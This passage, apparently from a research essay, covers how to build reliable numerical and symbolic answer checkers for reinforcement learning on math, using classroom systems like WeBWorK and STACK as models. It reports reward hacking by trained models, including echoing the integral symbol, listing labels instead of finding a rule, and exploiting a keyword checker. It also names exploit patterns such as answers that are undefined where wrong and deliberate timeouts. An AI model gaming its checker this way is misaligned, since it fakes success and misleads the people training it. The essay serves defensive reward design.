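In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) trained models to integrate functions, testing their answers with a numerical check much like WeBWorK's. The check uses intervals of length 0.1 around five random points between −10 and 10. On each interval, it compares the change in the model's answer with a numerical estimate of the integral, allowing a difference of up to 1%. It replaces any point close to a singularity, where the function grows without limit.

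WeBWorK discards a test point only if the teacher's answer is undefined there, and this rule is worth copying exactly. Suppose the reference answer is |x| and a model writes (√x)², which equals x for positive x and is undefined for negative x. A reward function that discarded every point where the model's answer was undefined would test only positive values and accept the answer. A model could then earn rewards by writing answers that are undefined wherever they would otherwise be wrong.

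Finding suitable points takes little extra computation, because the software can do it by evaluating the reference answer. Some designers choose a safe range instead. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (2026), which describes a search program rather than a trained model, uses 60 points between 0.2 and 5. ln x and √x are defined at all of these points, but because the points are all positive, the test can't distinguish x from |x|.

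However, the practice is of limited use for many training sets, because their answers are mostly numbers, which have no variables to evaluate. It matters for problems whose answers are formulas, but developers often leave those problems out.

### Fresh or fixed test points

A designer who tests answers at random points has to decide how often to change the points. Suppose the reference answer is 1000 + x and a model answers 1000, which passes WeBWorK's default test about 1 time in 32. If each problem's points never change, the model gets the reward every time on a problem whose points let the wrong answer pass, and never on the others. If the points change for every answer, the reward is noisy, because the same wrong answer sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

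The noise matters because methods such as GRPO compare answers within a group. Suppose the model writes 1000 in all eight attempts. If each attempt is tested at new points, there is a 22% chance that at least one passes. If exactly one does, it scores +2.65 and the other seven score −0.38, although all eight gave the same answer. Training then reinforces whatever else was different about the passing attempt, such as its wording. If all eight are tested at the same points, they get the same reward, so each scores 0.

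Sharing points doesn't help if the group also contains correct answers, because on an unlucky set of points 1000 would get the same reward as 1000 + x. It is best to share the points within a group but choose new ones each time the problem comes up, so that an unlucky set doesn't last.

This compromise is an inference, but two training results support parts of it. In the programming experiment by Plesner and colleagues, reversing the rewards of whole groups did less damage than reversing those of individual answers, which favours sharing. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker's error is harder to exploit if it doesn't always occur. Training collapsed when their checker accepted every answer containing "python". At 80% acceptance, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting the error. This favours changing the points, although the error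 they tested involved a keyword rather than a wrong formula.

Testing at more points reduces false positives with little extra computation. With ten points instead of five, the answer 1000 passes about once in 1,000 times. But adding points also makes the test more likely to reject a correct answer that is undefined in part of the range. The equivalent cube-root answer in Garrett's WeBWorK question would pass about 13% of the time with ten points, down from 36% with five. The designer therefore needs to fix the domain before adding points.

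### Testing a defining property

*RLVE* (2025), a collection of automatically generated training problems, checks antiderivatives by differentiation, as some classroom systems do. The software chooses an antiderivative, differentiates it and gives the model the result to integrate. If it chose the function to integrate at random, the answer might not have a formula.

The method is most useful when a problem has many correct answers. *FISolver* (2026) trains a model to find first integrals, which are quantities that stay constant as a system of differential equations evolves. For the system x′ = y, y′ = −x, one first integral is x² + y², because its rate of change is 2xy − 2yx = 0. Any multiple or power of it also works. FISolver gives the full reward to any valid first integral, however different it looks from the stored answer. For invalid answers, the reward depends partly on how many characters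 the model would have to change to reach the stored answer.

LADDER shows that a model can learn from this kind of reward. A small model's accuracy on undergraduate integrals rose from 1% to 82%. A larger one scored 73% on the qualifying test for MIT's Integration Bee, a student competition. The second result is stronger evidence because Simonds and Yoshiyama checked those answers against the official solutions instead of relying on the numerical check. They didn't compare the method with a reward based on stored integrals, so we don't know how much the method contributed.

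The designer has to write a check for each type of problem, and many problems have no convenient property to test. The bigger risk is that an answer can have the property without answering the question. The number 7 has zero rate of change in every system of differential equations, so a checker that tests only the rate of change would accept it as a first integral. A student would probably submit 7 only once, but a model that found it could use it for every problem of this type.

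### Refusing answers that restate the question

Early versions of LADDER's models learned to get past its answer check by responding with the integration symbol itself. This presumably worked because the software could evaluate the integral and find that it matched. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers. People who write STACK questions do much the same when they forbid the integration command.

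Filters are easy to add to a reward function, and a list of allowed operations is safer than a list of forbidden commands, which covers only the tricks that someone has thought of. If an answer to an integration problem may contain only numbers, variables, arithmetic and named functions such as sin and ln, the software can refuse everything else before evaluating it. It will also reject a correct answer that contains a function missing from the list, so the designer should check the list against the reference answers. The preference for allowed operations is an inference from the classroom cases, since no training experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of list.

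Limiting the allowed operations doesn't prevent every shortcut. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which models had to find a rule that explained some labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the labels came out right, and one model learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, which it did on up to 74% of the hard problems. A stricter checker, which presumably tested the rule on a disguised copy of the problem, almost eliminated the gap between the reward and the answers' true quality. The equivalent for algebra would be to test the answer's form or a second property.

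### Treating a failed test as missing data

STACK returns "fail" when a test breaks down, but many reward functions return only 1 or 0. VERIFY-RL, for example, gives 0 both to wrong answers and to correct ones that SymPy fails to match.

A reward function could leave undecided answers out of the calculation. The table shows the effect on the earlier group of eight answers, in which the checker couldn't match two correct inequalities with the reference interval.

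| Answer | Inequality gets 0 | Inequality left out |
|---|---|---|
| (−∞, −5) | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| k < −5 | −0.58 | no score |
| wrong | −0.58 | −0.71 |

Training no longer discourages the correct inequality, but the model can now avoid a penalty. A wrong answer scores −0.71, while an answer the checker can't decide on has no effect, so an unsure model could learn to write something unreadable. The counterexample experiment suggests this is a real risk. When a wrong counterexample and the answer "none" both earned 0, the model increasingly answered "none" if it was uncertain.

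Failures the model can't cause are therefore the safest to discard. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, seems to have moved toward this practice. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an earlier version whose reward function compared the answers as text if it couldn't parse them. A copy of the documentation hosted by Mintlify describes a version that returns no reward if it can't parse the reference answer, so the training program can skip that example.

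If only the model's answer is unreadable, a reward of 0 or less is reasonable. Some RLVE problems give a negative reward. In Sudoku, for instance, an unreadable grid gets −1 and a readable but wrong one gets 0. This is the reverse of classroom practice, where an unreadable answer usually carries no penalty. Penalizing the model makes sense because it can learn a fixed format quickly, as long as the problem states the format and the checker can read every correct answer written in it.

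Timeouts are harder to classify, because a correct answer may be slow to simplify, but a model could also cause a timeout by writing an enormous expression. LADDER's check allows two seconds, tries new points up to three times, and then marks the answer as unverifiable. Limiting answer length would make deliberate timeouts harder to cause.

### The bias from discarding problems

Discarding failed comparisons can remove whole kinds of problem. Xin's three-step checker returned no verdict on any of the 634 rewritten sets or 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3. If a training program skipped everything this checker couldn't read, the model would get no practice on problems whose answers are sets, and the average error rate on the remaining problems would look very low.

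Many developers already discard such problems before training, perhaps without noticing. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a strong model tried each problem up to eight times, and the developers kept the problem only if a rule-based checker accepted the model's most common answer. For problems from one source, the rStar2-Agent developers required at least two of 16 attempts to match the reference answer. These filters remove many problems with wrong reference answers, but they also remove problems that the strong model always solves in a notation the checker can't match.

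It is better to send undecided answers to a second checker and discard only those that remain undecided, since neither discarding nor a reward of 0 is right for every failure. Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where they are accurate and miss few correct answers, and a combined checker elsewhere, and their training results support this. They advise choosing a second checker that gives its verdict directly, because it is harder to fool.

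Developers should also count discarded problems by answer type. If they discard 40% of problems with interval answers but only 2% of those with integer answers, they can repair the checker or include more interval problems. Counting takes almost no effort, though no training experiment has yet shown how much it helps.

### Publishing test cases with known failures

Xin's audit is close to a reward designer's version of STACK's published results. It applies 43 kinds of rewrite to known answers, and Xin released the rewrites and every verdict. The tests produced 307,420 verdicts on five computers without the specialised processors that training needs, so they cost little compared with a training run.

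Such a list is particularly useful when software changes. Two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of Xin's pairs of equivalent answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* says that the developers chose Math-Verify after checking a small sample by hand, and noticed that some details of Math-Verify changed between versions. A developer who reran the listed cases after each update would see which verdicts had changed.

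One good objection is that a public list of wrong answers that pass shows how to exploit the checker. A model in ordinary training would more likely find a flaw by trial and error, but an agent that can search for information about its scorer might use the list. Developers could publish the false negatives immediately and each false positive after fixing it.

Second, a fixed list may not predict what happens in training, since a model can write answers that nobody included. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives some evidence that testing in advance is still useful. The researchers trained a model against several deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scored the same answers. An audit before training predicted the kind of outcome each weakened checker would produce. But the task involved rules written as computer code rather than mathematics, and the model was small.

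### Auditing refused answers in groups

A reward designer could group rejected answers, as STACK's reports do, by the type of reference answer, the notation the model used and the step where the comparison failed. Ten thousand rejected answers might then fall into a few dozen groups, and a person or a stronger model could read a handful from each.

Grouping matters because checkers' errors tend to cluster within problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between failures on eight answers to the same problem, though some of this may only reflect how hard the problems are. At that level of correlation, reading all eight answers gives about as much information about the overall error rate as reading 1.7 independent answers. An auditor should therefore read one or two answers from many problems instead of every answer from a few.

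Training evidence for the audit itself comes from a correction by Cai and colleagues, in which a small language model rechecks about 10% of rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker's false negatives depended on format, though the gains with real checkers were much smaller. The correction assumes that the small model is reliable, and it changes the training calculation without repairing the checker. Grouping could show which rule to repair, but this is an inference from the classroom.

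An audit that covers only refused answers can't find false positives (wrong answers that the checker accepts), which are the more dangerous errors in training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that what a developer normally observes during training is not, in general, enough to detect these errors, so the developer needs separate information about which answers are correct. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing only some of the answers and adjusting training based on the results reduced false positives and increased the number of correct answers. A designer who copies STACK's reports should therefore also audit some answers that received the full reward.
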